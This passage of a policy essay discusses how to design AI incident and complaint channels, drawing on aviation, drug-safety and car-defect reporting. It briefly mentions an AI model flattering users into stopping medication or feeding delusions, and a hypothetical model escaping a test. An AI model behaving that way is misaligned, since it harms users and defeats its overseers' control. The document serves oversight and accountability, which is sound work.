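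If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, but NASA can't order a fix. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather.

By the end of 2023 NASA had received almost 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful too, since they supply material for a public database, research and a monthly newsletter in which pilots can read about mistakes they might make themselves. Counting only the alerts as useful results would therefore greatly understate the system's precision.

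The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA's reporting system received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 39% fall in 2020 came when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so it doesn't mean that each flight was safer. The monthly average also rose from about 400 reports in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying.

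Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate because they provide neither the total number of incidents nor the number of flights. The immunity also affects which incidents people report. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has a good reason to file within ten days, while one who notices a confusing sign gains nothing personally by reporting it. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns that people often wrongly treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset.

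### Medicines and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has handled about 6 million reports a year, more than fifty times as many as NASA. For years it kept drug reports in a database called FAERS and medical device reports in another called MAUDE. In March 2026 the FDA replaced FAERS with a single platform for all the products it regulates, and it planned to move MAUDE there by the end of May.

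A report in FAERS, the FDA's database of adverse event reports, means that something bad happened to someone who used a product, not that the product caused it. The FDA also warns that the same case can appear twice, once from the patient and once from the company, and that nobody can use FAERS to calculate how common a side effect is.

Regulators and researchers can still look for products with an unusual mix of reports, a method called disproportionality analysis. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

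PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the product to the problem of interest, and b is the number of other reports about that product. For all other products, c is the number of reports about the same problem and d is the number of reports about anything else.

In an invented example, a regulator wants to know whether one AI model, Model X, has an unusual number of reports about self-harm:

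| | Self-harm | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 30 | b = 570 | 600 |
| All other models | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

Self-harm is the subject of 30 of the 600 reports about Model X (5%) and 50 of the 5,000 reports about other models (1%), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. If the share were the same for every model, about 9 of the 600 reports about Model X would concern self-harm.

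*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses typical criteria for a signal, which is a pattern that calls for further investigation. The criteria include at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Model X easily meets all three, with a chi-squared of about 61.

This would justify a closer look at Model X, but it would not prove that the model causes self-harm, or that its users harm themselves five times as often. Model X might be a companion chatbot that attracts lonely people. The PRR also depends on the number of unrelated reports. If an outage prompted 2,400 complaints about Model X, self-harm would fall to 30 of 3,000 reports, or 1%, and the signal would vanish. If the developer instead fixed the faults behind 300 of the other reports, the PRR would double to 10 without any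 change in self-harm.

The comparison group matters too. *A risk of serious anaphylactic reactions to asthma biologics* compares severe allergic reactions to antibody drugs for asthma with those to all drugs and to other antibody drugs, because doctors already knew that antibody drugs can cause such reactions. A regulator could similarly compare a companion chatbot with other companion chatbots, because a comparison with coding assistants would mostly reflect differences in what people use them for.

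### How publicity inflates reports

In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, which the authorities said was pharmaceutically identical. The next year, newspapers and then television reported that some patients blamed the new version for side effects, including suicidal thoughts. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that reached the national monitoring centre. It received 6 a month before any coverage, about 25 a month around the newspaper stories and 79 a month during the television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

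MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms and blame the medicine. That is plausible, but people may instead have finally reported symptoms they already had, and a count of reports can't distinguish the two explanations. Some side effects that television had not mentioned also seemed to increase. Reports of dizziness, for example, rose from 0.2 to 7 a month.

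Publicity can also inflate the number of reports about a real defect. Philips recalled breathing machines in June 2021 because their foam could break down. From 2011 to April 2021, the company sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to this problem. By September 2023 the FDA had received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths, according to the FDA's *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). Thirty was almost certainly far too few, but the later total doesn't show how many people the foam harmed. Many users would have had cancer or pneumonia anyway, and the recall gave them a reason to suspect the machine.

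In the example of Model X, suppose a news story led 30 more people to report self-harm. Self-harm would then account for 60 of 630 reports, and the PRR would rise from 5 to 9.5 even though the model had not changed.

The FDA's new platform may make such mistakes more common, because it publishes reports in nearly real time and lets anyone chart them. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) advises companies to prepare for more questions from lawyers and campaigners who might misread the data. The law firm's clients would benefit from less scrutiny, but false alarms can hurt patients as well as companies. MacKrill and colleagues cite Danish research linking bad publicity about statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients stopping the drugs and to more heart attacks.

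### A false alarm about weight-loss drugs

In July 2023, European and US regulators began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts among people taking semaglutide, sold as Wegovy and Ozempic, and similar drugs. Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024), in *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, searched a worldwide database and found 94 reports of suicidal thoughts with semaglutide. They calculated the reporting odds ratio, (a / b) / (c / d), which is usually close to the PRR. It was 1.45, with a margin of error from 1.18 to 1.77, and they wrote that the signal "warrants urgent clarification".

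Their data also gave reasons to doubt the signal. It did not meet both statistical criteria when they left out people who were also taking antidepressants, so some patients' existing depression may have contributed to it. These ratios also don't measure risk. The ratio for completed suicide was only 0.10, which as a measure of risk would mean that semaglutide prevents nine in ten suicides. A more likely explanation is that people often overdose on other drugs, which adds suicides to the comparison group.

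The FDA read its own reports individually and said in January 2024 that they showed no clear relationship between the drugs and suicidal thoughts. Many reports contained little information, and the patients might have had these thoughts for other reasons. Clinical trials showed no link either, but they included too few cases to rule out a small risk.

To settle the question, the FDA needed data on people who had not reported anything. It pooled 91 trials in which 107,910 patients had received either one of these drugs or a placebo. It also used insurance claims from 2.2 million people with diabetes to compare self-harm between those who had started one of these drugs and those who had started a different type of diabetes medicine. Neither analysis found an increased risk. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the labels of three weight-loss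 drugs. The labels had carried the warning since approval because of experience with older medicines, not because of the signal.

*Reporting patterns of suicide- and self-injury-related events involving liraglutide, semaglutide, and tirzepatide* suggests that official safety alerts temporarily increased reports by making doctors and patients more aware of the possible problem. Another analysis, *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events*, found no signal for semaglutide in the FDA's database. It found a reporting odds ratio of 18.1 for completed suicide with liraglutide, a related drug, but there were so few cases that the true figure could have been anywhere from 7 to 47.

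Drug regulators still need reports to find rare side effects that trials miss. About two-thirds of the FDA's major safety actions on drugs in 2009 relied on individual case reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. Even when a comparison of reports points to a real danger, the regulator may not act on it, as happened with a small American car.

### The General Motors ignition switch

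In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. A knee against the keys could be enough. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. The recalls eventually covered 8.7 million vehicles in the United States.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can make manufacturers recall unsafe cars, had received warnings for more than a decade. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined why NHTSA missed them. From January 2003 until the recall, the agency received 9,266 complaints about the affected models. Many must have concerned other faults, but some described the defect precisely. In June 2005 a Chevrolet Cobalt owner wrote, "Even with the slightest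 touch, the car will shut off while in motion."

By 2014 one employee was screening all of NHTSA's complaints, about 330 a day, while spending half his time on other work, which left less than a minute for each complaint. He forwarded about 10% to eight colleagues for closer examination. Of 926 complaints about the recalled GM cars that arrived between a change in record-keeping in 2013 and the recall, he forwarded 27, or 3%. His colleagues noted that 11 of these alleged that front air bags had failed to open, but set them aside for reasons such as "minimal hazard".

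Misleading categories also kept related reports apart. The complaint form offered 18 types of car part, and the screener estimated that 50% to 75% of complaints named the wrong one. In 2003 a Saturn Ion driver complained that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed this under headlight switches. GM filed reports of the same defect under engine cooling and electrical faults, and filed a bulletin to mechanics under steering.

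In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off. He concluded that the key had probably slipped and prevented the air bags from opening. GM sent his report to NHTSA, where two employees reviewed it without noting this explanation. Public access to complaints let an outsider see what the regulator had missed, though Morgan Lewis warns that it may also invite misreadings.

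In September 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation of the air bags, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. Managers rejected it that November, partly because an analyst had found that the Cobalt and the Ion drew air bag complaints at about the same rate as similar cars. They asked the employee to keep watching the problem, but he left in 2008 and nobody took over.

In 2011 NHTSA compared air bag reports for 22 models with possible problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths. This comparison was simpler than a PRR, but it pointed to a car with a deadly defect. It didn't identify the switch, and the agency opened no investigation. In 2012 and 2013 GM sent NHTSA 13 more reports that may have concerned the switch, but staff read only one before the recall. Staff said they had missed most of these reports because GM had begun sending documents as .docx files,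 which NHTSA's analysis software could not read.

The audit shows that more complaints would probably not have helped, because NHTSA already had the evidence and needed staff who understood that turning off the ignition could disable the air bags. It doesn't show that the screener should have forwarded more than 10% of complaints. It looked back at a defect already known to be real, and most of the complaints the screener set aside may have been trivial. It also did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it knew.

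### Do the lessons apply to AI?

NHTSA can divide complaints by the number of cars a manufacturer has built, and the FDA could follow millions of patients through their insurance claims. For chatbots, regulators usually have only the total user counts that companies occasionally release. These don't show how many people used a particular model or what they used it for.

Because the PRR compares reports only with other reports, a regulator could calculate it without usage data, but it could flag the wrong model. Suppose Model X, with its 30 self-harm reports, had handled 3 million conversations about suicide, and all the other models, with 50 reports, had handled 1 million in total. Model X would have 10 reports per million such conversations and the others 50. If people were equally likely to report harm from any model, Model X would be the safer choice by this measure, even though its PRR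 would still be 5.

Frequent software updates make the problem worse. Medicines rarely change, but when one does, doctors can fail to link new symptoms to the change. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a thyroid drug, Eltroxin, whose composition changed in 2011 while its name stayed the same. Patients developed hormonal problems, but their doctors did not suspect the new formula because they did not know about it. Similar changes had already led to hundreds of reports in Denmark and New Zealand, but the company had not properly informed Israel's health ministry.

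A chatbot's developer can change the model every week without changing its name. Suppose the 600 reports about Model X covered ten weekly versions, with 60 reports each. Six of the 60 reports about one version concerned self-harm, compared with 5 of the 540 about the other nine. The faulty version would have a PRR of 10. But if the reports did not identify the version, the regulator could calculate only the overall figure, 11 of 600, which gives a PRR of 1.8 and no signal.

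One fault in a chatbot can also cause several kinds of harm, as GM's switch did. A tendency to agree with users might encourage one person's delusion, another's suicidal plan and a third's decision to stop taking medicine. Together, the lawsuits against OpenAI allege all three. A form with fixed categories would separate these cases, and each category might then hold too few to stand out.

Software can now group reports by meaning, and would probably have grouped the complaints about knees and keys. It might not have connected them with the complaints about air bags, because making that connection required knowing how the car worked. Most people with comparable knowledge of chatbots work for the developers, and even they often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.

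Aviation's practice of offering immunity in exchange for reports suits the staff of AI companies better than it suits users. Like pilots, employees see mistakes from the inside and may fear for their careers if they report them. Users have less to fear, so immunity would give them little reason to report. Offering companies immunity for every incident would also be risky. NASA's system excludes deliberate violations and accidents, and those categories would cover many of the AI incidents that regulators most need to investigate. The EU's AI Office has the same problem the FAA first had, because it both receives reports about the largest models and punishes their developers.

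One advantage of reports about chatbots is that the conversation itself can be evidence. A saved chat shows what the chatbot wrote and when, whereas patients have to remember when a symptom began, and a news story may affect what they remember. Publicity can make someone more likely to send in a chat, but can't change its contents. While the model is still available, engineers can also repeat the conversation to see whether the fault recurs, though the chatbot may answer differently each time. The FDA took two and a half years to resolve the alarm about semaglutide, and in that time a developer might replace a chatbot's model several times.

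## How should a channel for AI complaints and incidents be designed?

A channel for AI complaints and incidents has to serve both the people who report problems and the regulators who read the reports. Someone who reports a harmful chatbot answer may want a correction, an apology or money, while the regulator may care more about whether the same fault affects other people. Much of the channel's design follows from this difference.

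### One entrance, two tracks

A person who wants redress needs a decision they can appeal, and the company must be required to respond. Staff must know who the person is and decide the case even if they have seen many like it. To learn about an AI system, staff need reports from as many people as possible, including people who made mistakes themselves, but they don't have to settle each report.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examine incident reporting in nine US industries. They find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine deters people who could describe what went wrong. Regulators can also be reluctant to invite reports that make their own work look bad. Wei and Heim suggest that each goal may need its own system.

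*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two US databases that work in these different ways. At the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the company concerned has to respond to each complaint. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often. VAERS reports helped to show that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination mainly affected younger men, which no single report could have shown. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that began with patterns in the CFPB's complaints. This may understate the value of those complaints, which the CFPB has long said inform its supervision of companies. But a bank can answer a customer's complaint without anyone checking how it treats its other customers.

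Two separate systems would require reporters to know in advance which one they needed. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids this problem. As Wei and Heim describe, people report to one contact point, and its staff pass reports of environmental damage to one agency and reports of railway accidents to another. An AI channel could use a single form that lets people say whether they want a decision on their own case. If they do, the report would go on a redress track, and a copy without their name would go on a learning track. All other reports would go only on the learning track.

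The learning team should not pass on what reporters admit about their own mistakes. It should still be free to tell enforcement staff which product to examine, or a company could protect itself from investigation by reporting its own misconduct. This arrangement requires a second team and some repeated work.

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, favors extending existing channels where possible over creating a new one. For example, the Food and Drug Administration would receive reports of faults in AI medical devices. This would save money and make use of specialists, but no existing channel clearly covers a general chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary national hub, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies might trust an agency that can't fine them, but its lack of power would also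 make it a poor place to seek redress. Either approach could have a single place to submit reports, as long as the staff there can forward them.

Users should also be able to report problems from inside the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a public authority. Few people will look for a regulator's website after a bad answer from a chatbot. But a company that runs its own reporting system can ignore the results, as Dai and colleagues point out. The report form could therefore include a checkbox for answers that hurt someone or could have, and ticking it would send a copy of the report to the public channel.

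Companies can't rely on automatic monitoring alone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. The figure covers operational incidents, so the share could be different for harmful answers. It might well be higher, because software can detect a server failure more easily than bad advice.

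### What the form should collect

People who report problems want a short form, but the people who receive the reports want detail. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. The paper's own form, developed with advice from 49 experts, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in total.

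The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other questions appear. The last question protects reporters, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime even when the purpose is to report it. If the answer is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.

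A form for the public could have similarly few fields: the product and version, the date, the conversation, the harm or near-harm, and whether the problem happens again. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know how the person reached the model, for example through its website or another company's app. Most forms collect only the model's name. Users rarely know the version, so the product should fill it in automatically. If the version is missing, a fault in one weekly update can go unnoticed among reports about other updates.

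Small ambiguities in a form's fields can make the answers useless. The European Commission's template for companies has a field for an incident's end date, which Sidhu and colleagues note could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. People filing reports should be able to mark a date as estimated or unknown. Chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt, so when people report whether they could reproduce a problem, "twice in five attempts" is more useful than "yes".

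If regulators face a flood of AI-written complaints, banning them would be a poor way to filter out junk. Staff can't reliably recognise AI-written text, and curl's developers found that people who send junk soon stop admitting that they used AI.

Asking for evidence is a more relevant test because it helps staff check whether the event happened. Anyone can use AI to invent a convincing story, but the developer's records won't contain a matching conversation. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the best evidence is a conversation identifier that staff can check with the developer. Nobody seems to have compared evidence fields with a ban, so the case for them rests on this reasoning and on curl's experience.

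Evidence fields also have drawbacks. A conversation may contain medical or family secrets, and removing names won't always protect them. People should be able to send only the relevant part, while the developer preserves the rest in case the two sides disagree about the context. Some people, such as a job applicant rejected by software, have no conversation to send. Staff may put a report without evidence lower in the learning queue, but they should not close a redress case because the complainant lacks evidence that the company holds.

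### Sorting 10,000 reports

Suppose a channel receives 10,000 reports, and 5% of them describe a real problem within its remit. A first filter passes 90% of those reports and 10% of the others. A second, independent filter with the same pass rates then checks the reports that passed the first.

| Stage | Real | Other | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 5% |
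| After one filter | 450 | 950 | 1,400 | 32% |
| After two filters | 405 | 95 | 500 | 81% |

The filters leave staff with a twentieth of the reports, but lose 95 of the 500 real ones. If a full examination takes 20 minutes, the second filter saves 300 hours by removing 900 reports, but it loses 45 real cases, or about one for every seven hours saved. That loss may be acceptable for reports of wrong birth dates, but not for reports of death or serious injury, which should therefore skip the second filter.

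The calculation also assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that give well-written reports higher scores will tend to pass the same fabrications. If half of the 950 false reports that passed the first filter were certain to pass the second, about 520 would remain instead of 95, and precision would be only 44%. Combining different checks is better, such as one that confirms the conversation exists and another that assesses whether the answer was dangerous.

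Staff should group reports about the same fault before rejecting any. A real report has a 19% chance of being rejected by one of the two filters. If three people report a fault and their reports pass or fail independently, the chance that all three are rejected is 0.19³, or less than 1%. The filters therefore mostly lose faults that only one or two people report. Under-reporting probably makes such faults common.

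Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the channel. They suggested matching reports by meaning instead of exact wording. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The channel can avoid choosing by creating one record for each fault and attaching every report to it. The duplicates are worth keeping because they help show how quickly people report a problem.

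Staff can then rank the faults by severity (how badly a fault harms each person), reach (how many people it affects) and novelty. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users may seem minor in one conversation but be serious across a society, so staff should score severity and reach separately. Novelty matters because an unfamiliar fault needs an expert, while staff can just count another report of a known one.

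The number of reports about a problem is a poor measure of how many people it affects. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so eager to agree that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues note that these answers were easy to share and often funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to have fed over several weeks. Their reports drew no comparably decisive response. This problem was probably harder to fix, but it was also less likely to go viral.

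Finally, staff should read a random sample of the rejected reports. In the example, 95 of the 9,500 rejected reports are real, or 1%. A sample of 300 would contain about three of them, from which staff could estimate only that the channel had missed somewhere between about 20 and 275 real reports. If a sample of 1,000 contained ten, the range would narrow to roughly 45 to 175. Staff could also sample more heavily from the 900 reports that failed only the second filter, because 5% of those are real. With regular sampling, the US car regulator might have found out what its only screener was setting aside.

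### Protecting reporters and giving some of them priority

Employees and contractors may know about faults that no user can see, but they risk their jobs by reporting them. The channel should keep their names from their employer, and the law should let them recover their job or pay if the employer retaliates. Anonymous reports protect people better but are harder to investigate. Much of this difficulty goes away if the channel's staff can question whistleblowers without learning their names, as the EU's AI Office can through its whistleblower inbox.

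Some people who report incidents also want to keep their reports out of court. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports through discovery. For AI, full secrecy would do more harm than good, because families who sue often need the company's records. The law could protect the report and the reporter's name while leaving logs and messages that existed before the report open to discovery.

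Even strong protection may not persuade companies to take part. US railways have a confidential reporting system modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined it by 2022. AI companies compete fiercely and have little reason to be more willing than railways to join, so a voluntary channel is unlikely to be enough for their most serious incidents.

Researchers need a different kind of protection, because testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime may break its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues consider a safe harbour essential. A company's promise is easier to obtain than a law, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. The main objection is that people who want to misuse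 a model could pretend to be researchers. The rules should therefore forbid researchers to access other people's accounts, and require them to report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details private while the company works on a fix.

The channel could also give priority to reports from organisations with a good record. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can make expert, independent organisations "trusted flaggers", and online platforms must deal with their notices about illegal content first. The flaggers must publish yearly reports, and a regulator can withdraw the status from one that keeps sending inaccurate notices.

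Britain gives priority to complaints about whole markets from consumer groups that the government has designated. These groups can make a "super-complaint" to the competition regulator, which must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In 2005 the charity Citizens Advice made one about payment protection insurance, which lenders sold alongside loans. The investigations that followed eventually led to restrictions on how lenders could sell it.

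For AI, trusted flaggers would suit urgent faults, and super-complaints would suit patterns such as biased credit scores. A designated group could complain about a pattern without first finding a client, which would avoid disputes like the one over noyb's complaint about VRT.

Giving trusted groups priority can also distort what a regulator investigates. A trusted group may push its own causes ahead of more serious ones, and companies could fund friendly groups to apply for trusted status. Groups should disclose their funding and reapply every few years, and the channel should reserve a fixed share of staff time for reports from everyone else. It should publish each group's record, but not judge a group only by the share of its reports that prove correct, because groups will then send only safe, familiar cases and hold back uncertain ones.

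### What happens after triage

Staff can't establish much without the company's records, so they need the power to demand logs, test results and internal messages, and to order the company to preserve them as soon as a serious report arrives. The company also needs a deadline for its answer, though early answers will often be incomplete. The European Commission's template allows for this by letting companies first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave the definite cause for a final report.

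There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes conduct. Wei and Heim cite research which found that US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced complaints about identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. Complaints are an imperfect measure of harm, but these laws seem unlikely to have made victims less willing to complain.

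Staff should answer everyone who files a report, even if only to say that they have added it to the record of a known fault. In redress cases, staff should give a decision and the reasons for it by a fixed date. If they miss the date, the complainant should be able to go to court.

One office's findings also need to reach others. Even within the EU, nobody has a duty to combine the reports that different bodies receive under the AI Act, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. With FLARE-AI, a reporter can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

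How soon staff should publish a report depends on whether it concerns safety or security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. Users benefit from an early warning that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but early details of a security flaw may help attackers. Staff could withhold those details until the company fixes the flaw or a deadline passes. Software security researchers often give companies 90 days.

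Some problems will never produce enough reports, however good the form is. The channel should therefore set aside money to inspect systems that affect many people who can't see how they work, such as software that screens job applicants. Outsiders can do some of this testing. Longpre and colleagues point to researchers who examined LinkedIn's recruiter search tool for gender and racial bias. The lack of complaints about such hidden systems is the reason to inspect them, though companies will object to inspections that no complaint prompted.

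### How the published proposals compare

The main disagreement is about how much companies should have to report. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) favours a broad system. Its paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining compulsory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. In a later publication, CSET lists what a compulsory report should contain, including the type of incident, the harm, technical data and the people affected. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate facts still unknown when the report arrives. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the system would include near misses.

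Gailmard and colleagues would at first require reports only for a short list of severe events and leave the rest to voluntary reporting, because broad criteria can swamp an agency with trivial reports. The share of trivial reports could be large. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, about 82% of the incidents that staff reported caused no harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

The narrow start seems more practical for most companies. But a few near misses are too serious to leave to voluntary reporting, such as a powerful model escaping from a test without hurting anyone. Only a handful of developers have such models, so requiring these reports would not overwhelm anyone. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have companies define in advance which events count. That could prevent some arguments over whether an incident was serious enough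 to report, although a regulator would have to check that the definitions weren't too lenient.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria that any country could use, and leaves each country to decide how to respond. Sidhu and colleagues found that the OECD framework covers how people use a system in more detail, CSET's includes more technical documentation, and the European Commission's focuses on identifying the exact product. These differences partly reflect different purposes. A report that only has to trigger an investigation can be much shorter than one that must explain the cause.

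In 2025, Longpre and other co-authors also proposed how outside researchers should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. Dai and colleagues call the proposal an important starting point, but object that flaw disclosure deals with reports one at a time. They want whoever runs a channel to decide in advance which patterns will trigger action.

| Proposal | Who would report | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
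| Longpre and co-authors (2025) | Outside researchers | A worksheet and procedure for disclosing flaws |
| Longpre and colleagues (2026) | Researchers and users | One form that can go to many recipients |
| CSET | Organisations must; others may | Standard contents and an independent investigator |
| OECD | Each country decides | 29 shared criteria |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Developers must report severe events; others may | A narrow start with regular reviews |
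| Dai and colleagues | Anyone a system affects | Patterns that trigger action |
| FAS | Volunteers | A national hub |

There is little evidence of how well any of these proposals works in practice. Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, which helped remove confusing terms. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up triage.

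### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how often a patient with arthritis should take methotrexate. The drug is usually taken once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. The chatbot recommends a daily dose, but a colleague notices the mistake.

The nurse presses the report button and ticks the box for an answer that could have hurt someone. The product fills in the version, date and conversation identifier. She asks the chatbot the same question five more times, gets the wrong answer once, and records that on the form. She doesn't want a decision on her own case, so her report goes only to the learning track.

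Software confirms with the developer that the conversation exists. Because the mistake could kill someone, the report skips the second filter, and a staff pharmacist reads it that day. The software has grouped the report with two earlier ones about other weekly medicines, neither of which had seemed urgent. Dai and colleagues give a similar example, in which doctors' feedback shows that an AI tool for writing up appointments tends to make errors with medicines taken on a schedule.

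Staff put the nurse's question to the current version 200 times and get the wrong answer 12 times, or 6%. The previous version gives the wrong answer once. Staff then order the developer to count the conversations about weekly medicines since the update. If there were 5,000, with the same error rate, about 300 people received a wrong schedule.

A week later, a man who followed the same advice complains from hospital and asks for compensation. His complaint goes on the redress track, and staff add the test results to his file without naming the nurse. He no longer has to prove by himself that the chatbot was faulty, though he still has to show that its advice made him ill. The developer has two weeks to answer. The man can appeal against the channel's decision or sue.

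After the developer changes the model, staff repeat the test 200 times without getting a wrong answer. The true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a wrong answer. Staff run these tests, publish a warning for hospitals, and tell the nurse and the patient what they found. They also add the question to a set that they will repeat after later updates.

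### Measuring whether the channel works

Precision is a more useful measure than the number of reports, but only when used with recall, the share of real reports that staff identify. In the example of 10,000 reports, recall is 81% after two filters. In practice, staff would have to estimate recall from their sample of rejected reports.

The channel should also publish how long people wait for a decision, and how long a fault lasts after the first report. These figures must include open cases, or staff could improve the average by leaving the hardest ones unresolved. Six months after a company promises a change, staff should test the product again and publish how often the change has lasted. They should also compare how often people in different areas and language groups get a remedy.

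Unreported problems are harder to measure, but comparing two sources can help. Suppose the channel finds 60 faults in a chatbot, independent testers find 50, and 20 are on both lists. The testers found a third of the 60 faults that the channel found. If they also found a third of all faults, there are about 150 in total, and the channel has found 40% of them. The true total is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the most obvious faults. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from aviation that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the US regulator's reporting systems.

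Tying a channel's budget to any single measure can encourage bad decisions. For example, staff could raise precision by rejecting every report that is hard to check, which would exclude most people whom an algorithm had wrongly turned down.
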